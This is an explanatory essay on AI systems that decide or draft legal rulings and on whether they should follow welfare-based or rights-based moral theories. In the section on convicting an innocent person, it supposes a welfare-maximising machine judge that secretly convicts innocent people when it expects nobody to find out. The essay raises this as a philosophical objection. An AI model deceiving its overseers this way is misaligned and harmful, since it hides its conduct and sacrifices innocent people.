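# Which Moral Theory an AI Judge Should Follow, and Whether Encoding Norms Blocks Moral Change

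## What an AI adjudicator is and why it needs moral judgments

An AI adjudicator is a computer system that decides legal disputes or drafts decisions for a human official to adopt. Courts in several countries and at least one large arbitration body now use systems that draft decisions. Statutes and earlier rulings settle much of what these systems handle. Where they leave a choice, the result depends on some view of what matters morally, and the two main candidates are theories that maximise welfare and theories that protect rights. Human judges can spend a whole career without declaring support for either. The designer of an AI adjudicator has less freedom to avoid taking a position, because the system will apply whatever view its design implies to thousands of cases. Moral norms also change, and a norm written into software may remain there after people stop believing in it.

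### Deciding alone, deciding subject to appeal, and drafting

How much a system's moral assumptions matter depends partly on who checks its output before it takes effect. A system that decides alone, with nobody checking, suits matters in which there is little to argue about, such as whether a fine has been paid. *ADID Expands AI Integration to Automate Key Judicial procedures, Notary Services* (The Law Reporters, 2026) reports that the projects the Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviewed in June 2026 included software that lifts travel bans and arrest warrants once a person has paid the fine.

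A system decides subject to appeal when its ruling binds the parties unless one of them takes the case to a human judge. The best known example, an Estonian "robot judge" for small claims, never existed. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing one, and other outlets repeated the story. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) added that human judges would be able to revise the machine's decisions. The story still circulates, although the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a debt-collection procedure with few, well-defined steps. One department of one courthouse handles these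 orders, and it receives about half of Estonia's civil cases. The ministry's machine-learning projects at the time were for transcribing hearings and removing names from published decisions.

Drafting is by far the most common role. The OECD's *AI in Government* describes courts in Buenos Aires that use ChatGPT to classify employment disputes and draft the decisions, and a system called MARIA that drafts reports for clerks at Brazil's Supreme Court. SUD.UA's *California Courts Are Testing an Artificial Intelligence System to Assist Judges* (2026) reported that a court in Los Angeles is testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that prepares draft rulings, mainly in civil cases. The judge formally decides everything in these cases, but a judge with a full docket may change little in a fluent draft, and the court then adopts the draft's moral assumptions.

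### Deployments and legal limits in late 2026

Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in its announced plans. The official statement of 28 July, published as Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department to implement world's first AI judicial platform* (2026), described a platform to support judicial decisions "under full human supervision and validation", to be introduced in phases over 18 months. The first phase began operating in September. Aletihad's Arabic report *"قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026) describes its main component, a "Judicial Assistant" for prosecutors and criminal courts. The assistant analyses certain types of case, recommends decisions and drafts judgments that cite statutes and past rulings. Its recommendations do not bind the judge or prosecutor, who makes the final decision, but it still proposes outcomes in criminal cases,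 where liberty is at stake.

Arbitration, in which the parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, has begun using AI in a narrower field. The American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both parties must opt in. They check the system's interpretation of their submissions, the system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator revises the draft if necessary and issues it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the system was trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The association plans to extend the system to other industries and larger claims.

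Under *Recital 61* of the EU AI Act (2024), AI tools may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides how a law is interpreted but does not impose duties by itself. The Act does impose binding requirements, such as documentation and human oversight, on the systems it lists as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system that searches past decisions and suggests text for a new one based on how similar cases came out. This system counts as high-risk because its combined output may materially influence the result. Software that only anonymises judgments is not considered high-risk.

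In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada permanently dismissed a lawsuit by T. Matthew Phillips, who accused a state judge, Mari Parlade, of relying "wholly" on AI to decide motions in a family case. Phillips argued that a judge who hands over the decision has performed no judicial act and so loses immunity from lawsuits. The court disagreed because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the dispute arose from a case pending before Parlade. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, points out that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that Parlade used AI at all. FindLaw rightly calls the ruling narrow, because immunity settles only whether a litigant can sue the judge. Whether a machine-made ruling should stand is a matter for appeal.

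A Canadian court has faced a question closer to that one, though about an arbitrator. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in which, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an AI tool had invented every legal citation. The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI for assistance but held that they may not delegate the core of the decision to it. The invented citations made this an easy case. It would be much harder to detect an arbitrator signing a competent AI draft without thought. Informal use of AI is already common among judges. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) cites a survey by Northwestern researchers in which 60% of 112 judges had used at least one AI tool and just over 22% used one weekly or daily.

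### Rules, standards and hard cases

Engineers build these systems in two basic ways. A code-driven system applies if-then rules that people wrote in advance, such as "if a driver's blood alcohol is over the limit, suspend the licence for twelve months." A data-driven system learns its behaviour from examples, as the AI arbitrator did from construction awards. Large language models such as ChatGPT are data-driven. People write a code-driven system's moral choices into its rules, where a reader of the code can find them. The moral choices in a data-driven system are spread across millions or billions of learned numbers, and often the only way to discover them is to give the system cases and see what it does.

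Some laws are easier to program into an AI adjudicator than others. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes the result before the facts arise. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves the adjudicator to work out the result afterwards. Programmers can write the speed limit in one line, but to encode reasonable care they must first replace it with a set of rules, which requires someone to decide what is reasonable.

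Precedent is the practice of deciding similar cases as earlier courts decided them. If a court has held a shop liable for a puddle that staff ignored for an hour, the next customer who slips in a neglected puddle should win too. But if the next puddle had been there for only ten minutes, someone has to judge which similarities and differences between the cases matter. In a hard case, statutes and precedents do not settle the result at all. For example, a couple might divorce in a place where no law or ruling determines who may keep their frozen embryos.

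### Where moral judgment enters

An AI adjudicator can decide a great many cases without making moral judgments, by applying the stated legal rule regardless of sympathy or the merits of the outcome. Lawyers call this approach formalism. It is insufficient in several situations, of which hard cases are only the most obvious.

Open terms in the law are one reason an adjudicator needs moral judgments. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", but a dictionary won't settle whether it is cruel to imprison a fifteen-year-old for life. One adjudicator might look at how much the prisoner suffers, another at whether the sentence is out of proportion to the crime. A committed formalist can make fewer moral choices, but can't avoid them entirely. They can ask what "cruel" covered when the amendment was adopted, or count how courts have applied it since, without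 forming a moral opinion about the punishment. But these two methods give different answers in some cases, and the amendment contains no instruction to prefer either. The usual reasons for choosing between them concern whether the dead should govern the living and whether legislators or judges should decide, so the formalist still makes one moral choice, which is the choice of method.

Rules also conflict. For example, when a newspaper prints a minister's medical records, the law protects both the freedom of the press and the privacy of patients. Lawyers have tie-breakers, such as preferring the later statute to the earlier one, but these don't help when both protections are in the same constitution and have equal rank.

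An adjudicator also has discretion over what follows from a finding. A statute may punish theft with up to five years in prison without specifying how long a particular thief should serve. To choose a sentence, the adjudicator must weigh deterring others, what the thief deserves and the chance of reform. Similarly, a court that finds a factory liable for polluting its neighbours' land may be able to close the factory or make its owner pay for the damage. Both remedies follow from the same finding of liability, but they affect the neighbours and the factory's workers very differently.

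The last place is peculiar to machines, or at least machines make it visible. Somebody has to choose what the system optimises. Suppose a system forecasts, for each arrested person, the probability *p* that the person will commit a serious crime if released before trial. Let *R* be the harm of releasing someone who goes on to commit the crime, and *D* the harm of jailing someone who would not have. Leaving other costs aside, release has an expected harm of *pR* and detention an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*D*. A system that minimises expected harm therefore detains whenever

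*p* > *D* / (*D* + *R*).

If the designers count the two harms as equal, the threshold is 50%. If they count the needless jailing as four times as bad as the crime, it rises to 80%, and if they count the crime as four times as bad, it falls to 20%. A person with a forecast of 40% therefore goes home if the harms count equally, but goes to jail if the crime counts as four times as bad. No amount of data about reoffending can determine the ratio of *D* to *R*.

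A designer who tries to avoid choosing a ratio by training the system to imitate past judges in effect approves whatever ratio those judges' conduct implied. The system also inherits their prejudices.

This need for moral judgments is central to the legal scholar Cox's argument, in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), about whether machines should judge at all. Hercules is an imaginary judge of superhuman ability invented by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Defenders of machine judging often say that people are owed a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox answers that this assumes the builders know what "better" is. They may face normative uncertainty, which means not knowing what ought to be done even when all the facts are known. Cox's example is a self-driving car that must hit either one person or five. Even if sensors established exactly what each choice would do to each victim,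 the owner could still be unsure which way the car should turn.

Cox distinguishes this uncertainty from two problems that are easily mistaken for it. One is the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its builders want. The other is the political problem of settling a disagreement among people who each feel sure. A builder who solved both might still not know what to want. Human judges face the same uncertainty, and Cox concludes that a judge who responds to it rationally will often write an opinion that does not fully match the reasoning behind the decision, so humans have no clear advantage over machines in explaining themselves. But building a machine "usually requires hardwiring objectives", and a fixed objective can exclude the doubt a thoughtful judge would have taken into account. That claim fits the bail system above very well. It fits a language model less well, because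 a user can tell the model in plain words to weigh several moral views, although its training will still affect how it weighs them.

### Welfare, rights and moral progress

A welfare-based theory ranks decisions only by how well off they leave people. The classic example is utilitarianism, which the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham set out in the late eighteenth century. It holds that the right decision is the one that produces the greatest total happiness, counting each person's happiness equally. Later versions measure welfare by the satisfaction of people's preferences, or by goods such as health and friendship, and some give extra weight to gains for the worst off. In all these versions, a contract, a property title or a defendant's innocence matters only through its effects on people's lives, including the lives of people outside the courtroom, who will adjust their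 behaviour to the ruling. Punishment counts as a harm to the person punished, so a court needs a larger benefit to justify it.

In a rights-based theory, individuals have claims that a gain in total welfare is not enough to override. Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means to other people's ends, and Dworkin described rights as trumps over the community's general goals. A court that takes this view first asks who has a claim against whom and considers total welfare only afterward, if at all. Few defenders of such theories think every right is absolute, and many would let a sufficiently great catastrophe outweigh one. They also disagree about which rights exist and what to do when two conflict. In the bail example, a welfare-based designer tries to measure *D* and *R* as accurately as possible, while a rights-based designer may object to the formula itself because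 they believe the state may not jail people for crimes they have not committed, whatever the forecast.

These theories also supply standards for judging how the law develops. Moral change is any shift in accepted norms, for better or worse, while moral progress is a shift for the better by some stated standard. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the highest court for England and Wales, abolished the old rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. That change was progress by both rights-based and welfare-based standards, since it recognised a woman's claim over her own body and spared people grave harm. The laws that imposed racial segregation in the American South after the Civil War were also moral change, but for the worse. If a country starts to detain many more suspects before trial and crime falls sharply, a welfare-based theorist may count that as progress and a rights-based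 theorist as decline. They would then disagree about whether software that slowed the change was an obstacle or a safeguard.

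## How a welfare-based adjudicator would decide

A welfare-based adjudicator chooses, from the rulings the law allows, the one that will probably leave people best off. It predicts how each ruling would affect the parties and how other people would change their conduct in response. It then assigns values to those effects and issues the ruling with the highest total. Judges have long reasoned loosely in this way, but a designer who wants a machine to do it has to specify quantities that a judge can leave vague.

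### From possible rulings to a total

Suppose a tenant who has lost her job owes three months' rent, and the landlord asks the court to evict her. The court can legally order the eviction, impose a repayment plan or cancel the debt. The figures below are invented and show gains and losses in units of welfare, compared with the situation before the ruling.

| Ruling | Tenant | Landlord | Future tenants | Total |
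|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evict now | −40 | +12 | 0 | −28 |
| Repayment plan | −13.5 | +5.5 | −15 | −23 |
| Cancel the debt | +10 | −15 | −40 | −45 |

The plan's figures for the tenant and landlord are averages. There is a 70% chance that the tenant catches up, in which case she neither gains nor loses overall and the landlord gains 10 units. There is a 30% chance that she fails and loses her home later, in which case she loses 45 units and the landlord loses 5. Future tenants are worse off because landlords who expect delays will demand bigger deposits or turn away applicants with unsteady work. The adjudicator orders the plan because its total is 5 units higher than eviction's. But if the harm to future tenants were 25 units instead of 15, eviction would have the higher total, and nobody in the courtroom is likely to have good evidence about the size of that harm.

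In general, the expected welfare of a ruling *r* is

EW(*r*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *r*) × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*s*)

where *s* is one way things could turn out, P(*s* | *r*) is its probability if the court issues *r*, *U*ᵢ(*s*) is the welfare of person *i* in that outcome, and *w*ᵢ is the weight that person's welfare receives. The inner sum adds up everyone's welfare in one outcome, and the outer sum averages over the outcomes. In classical utilitarianism every weight is 1.

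The designer must decide who counts before the system can calculate anything. If only the parties counted, the totals above would be −28 for eviction, −8 for the plan and −5 for cancelling the debt, so the court would cancel the debt. The designer must also choose a measure of welfare, which can change the result, for instance when a tenant has grown used to a damp flat and no longer complains. A designer who favours the badly off gives them weights above 1. Doubling the weight of every tenant, present and future, would still leave the repayment plan with the highest total.

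The system's designers must also decide how much, if at all, to discount future welfare. At 3% a year, a harm 50 years away counts for about 23% as much as the same harm today, and at 1% a year it counts for about 61%. Utilitarians disagree about all of these choices, so an instruction to maximise welfare leaves much of the system's decision procedure unspecified.

### The Hand test for negligence

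The best known welfare calculation in the common law concerns negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, who shares a name with the company whose drafting tool a Los Angeles court is testing, heard a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Someone who omits the precaution is negligent if

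*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a barge attendant costs 9,000 dollars a season and would prevent an accident that otherwise has a 1% chance of causing a 1,000,000 dollar loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 dollars. The attendant costs less than that, so an owner who did without one was negligent and must pay for the accident. If the attendant had cost 11,000 dollars, the owner would owe nothing for the same accident.

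The adjudicator counts only the part of the risk that the precaution removes. If an attendant would only have cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%, having one was worth 8,000 dollars, and the owner was right not to spend 9,000. The ruling comes too late to help this barge, so its value is in how it affects other owners, who will spend 9,000 dollars on care if they otherwise face an expected bill of 10,000.

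The Hand test appeals to programmers because it gives clear steps for deciding what counts as reasonable care. *The Reasonableness Machine* (2021) challenges the conventional wisdom that legal standards are hard to turn into code because they lack such steps. The test also builds in moral assumptions that are easy to miss. It counts a dollar saved by the owner as much as a dollar lost by a stranger, and somebody has to put a price on a broken back or a death before the test can cover injuries to people.

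### Wealth as a substitute for welfare

Dollars are only a rough guide to welfare, since a 9,000 dollar precaution could ruin a ferryman but barely affect a shipping line. Richard Posner, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, nonetheless proposed in the late 1970s that courts should maximise wealth. He defined wealth as the money value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for a thing or, if they already own it, what they would demand to give it up. Courts can find evidence of prices much more easily than of happiness. Posner also thought that wealth maximisation protects people better than utilitarianism does, since a thief who would enjoy a bicycle more than its owner has no claim to it without the money to buy it.

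Dworkin replied in 1980 that wealth is not a value. In his example, Derek is poor and ill, and owns a book that is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for 2 dollars, but only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay 3 dollars for it, though he might never open it. If an official takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment, society is a dollar wealthier. Dworkin denied that the extra dollar makes the situation better in any respect, so on his view there is no gain for Derek's loss to outweigh.

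Dworkin's objection succeeds against wealth as an ultimate goal. It is much weaker against wealth as evidence of welfare when the parties have similar means, such as two shipping companies, and Posner himself later retreated to defending wealth maximisation as a practical guide for judges. Even as a guide, wealth maximisation can be circular. A family with a right to stay in its home might refuse 50,000 dollars to leave, but be unable to raise 5,000 to buy the same right if it didn't already have it. Whichever side the court gives the right to may then be the side that values it more, so the court cannot use those prices to decide who should have it.

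### Whether fairness can make everyone worse off

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Fairness versus Welfare*, argued that legal policies should be assessed only by their effects on individuals' welfare, with no independent weight for fairness. On this view, a judge should consider what a criminal deserves, or a wrongdoer's duty to compensate the victim, only where doing so makes people better off. They define welfare to include everything people value, including their feelings for others. Their standard can also take account of equality, because the function that combines individuals' welfare into a total can favour the worst off.

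Kaplow and Shavell's best known argument relies on the Pareto principle, the principle that one policy is better than another if everyone is better off under it. In *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle* (1999), they imagine drivers who are all equally likely to cause an accident or to suffer one. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay for the harm they cause only if they were at fault, whereas under strict liability they always pay. Suppose each driver's welfare is 100 under negligence and 90 under strict liability, and an analyst adds 5 points to negligence because it seems fairer to charge only wrongdoers. In this case, negligence ranks higher with or without the added points.

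Now suppose the cost of proving fault in court rises until welfare under negligence drops to 88. Every driver would be 2 points better off under strict liability. The analyst still scores negligence at 88 + 5 = 93 and strict liability at 90, and so picks the rule that is worse for everyone. The same problem arises with a smaller weight on fairness. With a weight of 1, for example, it occurs when welfare under negligence is 89.5.

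The littering example is closer to ordinary politics. Suppose litterers deserve a fine of $50, but a fine of $75 would deter just as many with fewer police. If the tax savings are large enough, everyone expects to be better off with the higher fine, including people who sometimes drop litter. Someone who gives enough weight to what litterers deserve will still keep the fine at $50.

They also have a general proof, set out by Taggart (2016) in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, that does not require people to start in identical positions. If an evaluation gives fairness any weight of its own, there must be two situations, A and B, where each person is as well off in A as in B but A ranks higher because it is fairer. The proof assumes that the ranking is continuous, meaning that tiny improvements shift it only by tiny amounts. So if everyone in B gets a small enough amount more of something they all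 want, the evaluation will still favour A, even though everyone is now better off in B.

The proof is valid, so a critic of its conclusion has to reject a premise, most obviously the Pareto principle. Anyone who believes that a promise matters apart from its effects already thinks that welfare is not everything, and may accept a small loss to everyone in order to keep one. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that reason alone does not show it is wrong to choose rules that hurt everyone. But they ask people who value fairness because it protects someone to say whom it protects when everyone is worse off. Taggart concludes that the argument gives no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics. It does seem to assume most of what it needs when used against someone who never accepted the Pareto principle.

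The continuity assumption can also be challenged. A defender of rights could say that people may waive them, so that a right gives way whenever everyone would gain by setting it aside. The evaluation would then switch abruptly from rights to welfare once the last person stood to gain. Kaplow and Shavell find this odd, because moving one person from a penny better off to a penny worse off could change the whole basis of the decision. But the law has many such switches. A surgeon may operate on a patient who consents, but operating on one who refuses is battery, however slight the patient's reason.

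Other objections are weaker. The argument concerns which principles a person can hold consistently, so it doesn't matter that almost no legal rule benefits everyone in practice. Another objection is that people care about fairness and resent unfair trials, but Kaplow and Shavell count this resentment as a loss of welfare like any other. Taggart notes that their answer has a limit, because some people want the law to respect fairness for its own sake, and a court that gives fairness no weight of its own cannot satisfy them.

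A designer who adds a fairness bonus to a welfare formula should therefore expect the system to choose, in some possible case, a ruling that is worse for everyone. That is a good reason to check how large the bonus is, but it is a reason to remove the bonus only if the designer thinks no amount of fairness could justify such a ruling.

### Judging the ruling or judging the rule

An adjudicator could apply the welfare standard to each ruling or to general rules. An act utilitarian chooses the individual act with the best effects. A rule utilitarian finds the rules that would have the best effects and then follows them, even when breaking one would do more good. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) called the act version "extreme" and the rule version "restricted". He defended the extreme version and called it superstitious rule worship to follow a rule when breaking it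 would do more good.

Suppose a rich lender sues a poor borrower. The money would do more good in the borrower's hands, which gives an act utilitarian judge a reason to let the borrower keep it. A rule utilitarian judge would reject a rule excusing all poor borrowers, because it would badly hurt the poor by leaving them with nobody to borrow from. An act utilitarian would also count that effect if lenders were likely to hear about the ruling and adjust. The two methods therefore agree in most published cases and differ mainly over rulings that few people will learn about. They are even closer when the judge is a program, because it will decide the next similar case the same way. Choosing its answer to one case is almost the same as choosing a rule.

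An act utilitarian can also follow rules as a precaution against mistakes. If a judge who weighs every case finds the best ruling 85% of the time, and a simple rule produces it 90% of the time, the judge should follow the rule. This reason disappears if a machine that weighs every case gets 95% right. How much of the argument for legal rules would remain depends on their other purposes, and the hardest test of those is the conviction of an innocent person.

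### Convicting an innocent person

In the standard example, a mob is about to riot over a murder, and a sheriff can prevent the riot only by framing an innocent man. If the riot has an 80% chance of killing five people, the expected toll is four deaths, against one if the man is framed and executed. McCloskey (1965) argued in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* that utilitarianism, interpreted consistently, requires unjust punishments of this kind. McCloskey thought rule utilitarianism was no more satisfactory than act utilitarianism.

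Some utilitarians accept the verdict and argue that the example is unrealistic. Our horror at framing people, they say, suits the real world, where sheriffs can't foresee riots so precisely, and a moral theory has to contradict common opinion sometimes if it is to correct it. This defence has some force, but it is awkward for the designer of a system meant to make precise forecasts.

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) defends utilitarianism differently, by separating the justification of a practice from the justification of an action within it. A legislator may ask whether a system of punishment benefits society, while a judge within that system asks whether this defendant broke the law. Critics of utilitarianism imagine an official with authority to convict an innocent man whenever it would be useful, so Rawls asks who holds that authority and under what rules. He calls this institution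 "telishment". Its officials may stage the trial of an innocent person when there is a wave of similar crimes and they believe the trial serves society.

Rawls thinks the institution would almost certainly do more harm than good. Nobody could effectively check the officials, since their work depends on deception. Citizens would not know whether a convict had committed a crime or whether they would be punished next. Telishment would also weaken deterrence, because punishment deters people only if they can avoid it by obeying the law. Suppose committing a crime brings a 30% chance of a ten-year sentence and staying innocent brings a 1% chance. Crime then adds 2.9 years to a person's expected sentence. If people know that telishment has raised the risk for the innocent to 5%, crime adds only 2.5 years.

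On Rawls's account of practices such as punishment and promising, this reply works even for a machine that can calculate reliably case by case. Rawls rejects the "summary" view of these practices, on which rules only record how past calculations came out. On that view, perfectly rational utilitarians would have no rules, because people need such records only when they cannot apply the utilitarian principle quickly and without error. An accurate machine would therefore not need the rule against convicting the innocent, and any protection the rule provides would be lost. Rawls argues that a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood baseball. Similarly, a machine appointed as a judge has no authority to trade an innocent defendant for public order, however good its forecasts are.

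But someone has to decide whether to make the machine that sort of judge or a general calculator of welfare, and a utilitarian designer will decide by the effects. Most of Rawls's reasons still apply. Better forecasts would not reassure citizens who knew that the court might convict them for something they had not done, and such a court would still weaken deterrence. These reasons depend, however, on people knowing that the court can convict the innocent. A machine that did so secretly, and only when it was nearly certain that nobody would find out, would avoid most of the harms Rawls lists, and better forecasts would let it do this more often. Rule utilitarianism adds little protection, since a machine can follow a rule with thousands of exceptions, including one that allows it to convict an innocent person when no one will know and lives depend on it.

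Rawls's reply therefore holds for a machine with public powers whose workings outsiders can inspect, but not for a secret one. Even where it holds, the innocent are safe because of a prediction about trust and deterrence, which is not why most people think it is wrong to frame them.

### Micro-directives

A machine that calculated case by case could also tell people in advance what it would decide. Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, call these advance instructions micro-directives. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands covering every possible situation. When a citizen faced a legal choice, the system would send them the command for that situation. The command would be as clear as a rule and fit the situation as closely as a standard.

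In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) use drink-driving to illustrate the appeal. A fixed alcohol limit is too strict for some drivers and too lenient for others. A ban on driving while "unduly dangerous" fits everyone in principle, but leaves much to police officers' judgment. A machine could instead monitor a person's driving and tell them to stop when it becomes unsafe. Endicott and Yeung don't object to this use in principle, but they do object to replacing law generally with such commands, which they regard as managing people instead of governing them by law.

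In *Why Personalized Law?*, Eidenmueller (2022) argues that personalised law fits most naturally with welfarism or utilitarianism and is best justified by it. He doubts supporters' claim that personalised law is a neutral tool that can serve whatever goal lawmakers choose. Eidenmueller's Oxford Law Blogs post (2022) calls personalised law welfare maximisation "turbocharged by technology" and warns that the radical version would end in a totalitarian dystopia.

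Micro-directives are often criticised for presupposing a single legal goal. Taken literally, this criticism is too strong, because Casey and Niblett write of "complex legislative goals", and a formula can combine as many goals as lawmakers like. But lawmakers would have to supply the weights, and without them the machine has nothing definite to maximise. A program whose only goal was to minimise road deaths would set every speed limit at zero, so lawmakers would have to state how many hours of travel are worth one life, and how much cleaner air is worth either. Legislatures usually avoid this. One member votes for a limit of 50 kilometres an hour because of accidents and another because of pollution, and they never have to agree on how to weigh the two.

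A deeper form of the criticism is that some laws exist to let people make their own decisions, whatever they decide. Endicott and Yeung discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz about people who die without a will. Fixed rules now give the property to a spouse, then to children, and so on. Porat and Strahilevitz would instead use data about the dead person's behaviour to infer who they would have wanted to inherit. Endicott and Yeung extend the idea to people who did leave a will. A will can be out of date or written in a bad week, so if the inferences were good enough, the state could satisfy people's preferences better by ignoring their wills. Endicott and Yeung think this mistakes the purpose of inheritance law, which is to give owners the power to settle their own affairs.

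A welfare theorist could reply that people value this power, so taking it away would reduce their welfare. That is probably true of wills. But the case for keeping the power then depends on how strongly people feel about it, and a generation raised with very accurate predictions might not mind losing it.

### Limits of measurement and computation

Nobody has an instrument for comparing one person's welfare with another's. Two people who each rate their lives at seven out of ten may mean different things, and the figure of −40 for the evicted tenant could as easily have been −20 or −80. Willingness to pay provides a common scale, but it favours the rich. A designer can adopt a convention, such as counting a year of healthy life equally for everyone, but that is a moral decision about how to treat people, which no measurement could confirm.

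Probabilities are hard to estimate even when everything is in dollars. In the barge example, the owner is negligent only if the chance of an accident is above 0.9%. To distinguish a true rate of 1% from 0.9% with the confidence statisticians usually want, an adjudicator would need records of roughly 40,000 comparable seasons. Few kinds of accident have records like that, and many of those that do are routine enough for the parties to settle without a ruling.

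Ordinary court records can never contain some of the data. A bail court learns whether the people it released committed crimes, but not what the people it jailed would have done. A housing court learns what happened to the tenants it evicted, but not how they would have fared on a repayment plan. Assigning rulings at random would fill the gap, but few people would accept a court that decided evictions by lottery. People also react to the adjudicator itself, so figures on how landlords behaved under the old courts are a poor guide to how they will behave once they can predict every ruling.

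If 40 yes-or-no facts could matter to a decision, they can combine in more than a trillion ways, and almost none of those combinations will have come before a court. A data-driven system handles new combinations by generalising from the ones it has seen, usually without any way to check the result. Faster computers let it consider more rulings and consequences, but they do not provide the missing observations. In the eviction case, eviction is better than the repayment plan if the harm to future tenants is above 20 units, and worse if it is below. If the evidence only places that harm between 10 and 32, a strict maximiser will take the midpoint, 21, and evict the tenant.

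## How a rights-based adjudicator would decide

A rights-based adjudicator first identifies the rights at stake and rejects every ruling that would violate one. If no ruling respects them all, it has to resolve the conflict between them. It then considers other goals, such as total welfare, only to choose among the rulings that remain.

In the eviction case, the landlord has a contractual right to the rent, so the adjudicator rules out cancelling the debt. If a statute gives tenants who lose their jobs time to pay, immediate eviction violates the tenant's right, and the adjudicator orders the repayment plan. If the lease entitles the landlord to the flat after two missed payments and no statute says otherwise, the plan violates the landlord's right, and the adjudicator orders eviction. The harm to future tenants, which decided the case for the welfare-based court, matters only if both rulings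 respect everyone's rights. The adjudicator therefore needs fewer forecasts but a much more exact account of who is entitled to what.

### Side constraints, trumps and thresholds

The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the strictest structure in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of minimising rights violations. This matters when violating one right would prevent several worse violations. If the sheriff facing the mob wants as few violations as possible, he will frame the innocent man. Nozick called that approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it because it uses one person, who has only one life, as a resource for others. He left open whether a constraint might give way to prevent a catastrophe. The German Constitutional Court took a stricter line in 2006, when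 it held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people aboard.

Dworkin's trumps are weaker. They defeat ordinary collective goals, such as slightly quieter streets, but may yield to another right or to an emergency. Dworkin distinguished arguments of principle, which try to show that someone has a right, from arguments of policy, which try to show that a decision would advance a goal of the whole community. In one of his examples, a 1973 English case, workmen carelessly cut a power cable and a nearby factory had to shut down. A court could consider whether the factory's owner had a right to compensation for the lost profits, or whether making careless contractors pay such bills would be good for the economy. Dworkin thought judges should decide on the first ground, even in hard cases, and leave the second to legislatures, because otherwise the loser pays for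 a duty that the court invented after the event because it was useful.

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontology adds an explicit point at which enough is at stake that such acts stop being wrong. With a threshold of 1,000 lives, the sheriff may not frame a man to save four people or 900, but may do so to save 1,000. The higher the threshold, the more the theory differs from utilitarianism. It would be nearly utilitarian with a threshold of two lives and nearly absolute with a threshold of a billion.

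Critics say any such number is arbitrary, since one more person in danger turns a forbidden act into a permitted one. But many real boundaries are vague. Heaps of sand exist, even though nobody can say how many grains make one. This reply works better for a human judge, who never has to state the number, than for a programmer, who does. The programmer could instead set a wide range and have the system refer every case within it to a person.

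### Hercules and his two tests

An adjudicator with any of these structures still has to find out which rights people have. Dworkin described how Hercules, his imaginary judge, would do this. An interpretation of the law must both fit past law and justify it by showing it in its best moral light.

Dworkin's main illustration is an English case in which a mother was at home when a careless driver injured her family. She learned of the accident about two hours later, went to the hospital, and suffered severe shock at what she found. Earlier courts had compensated people who suffered shock at the scene. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains that Hercules writes down candidate principles before he reads the precedents. One is that nobody may recover for emotional injury, and he rejects it because the precedents contradict it. Another is that people may recover for shock at the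 scene but not for shock suffered later. It matches the precedents, but he rejects it too, because it draws a line without stating any principle of justice.

Two of the remaining candidates let people recover for any injury the driver could reasonably have foreseen, but one makes an exception when the damages would be far out of proportion to the driver's fault. Hercules checks the remaining candidates against the rest of the law. If more than one fits, he picks the one that puts the community's legal record in the best light. This depends partly on what he thinks is just and partly on his community's moral opinions. Where the two conflict, he needs a higher-order principle, for example that majority opinion should usually prevail but counts for much less when basic constitutional rights are at stake.

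The requirement of fit stops Hercules from simply enacting his own morality. *Virtues and Verdicts*, The New Republic's review of Dworkin's *Justice in Robes*, notes that Dworkin thought equal citizenship required a decent minimum of housing, food and medical care, but denied that American courts could insist on it, because it did not fit the constitutional system. An American Hercules could not cancel the tenant's debt on that ground. But Dworkin did think the US Supreme Court was wrong to deny dying patients a right to a doctor's help in ending their lives. The Court had already protected other intensely private choices, and he believed the principle that best justified those rulings covered this choice too.

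### Whether anyone can build Hercules

Dworkin held that even hard cases have a right answer, which ordinary judges may miss because they lack Hercules' time and ability. *Dworkin's dream* proposes that deep learning could lead to a superintelligence that makes that answer attainable. In *The Algorithm of Justice*, Grzesiowski (2026) calls Hercules "the archetype of the algorithm of justice". The algorithm would take in the facts, rules, principles and past cases and return the correct interpretation, unaffected by the judge's mood or politics. At first, human judges would still establish the facts and issue the decisions, but they would have to explain in writing any departure from the algorithm's answer.

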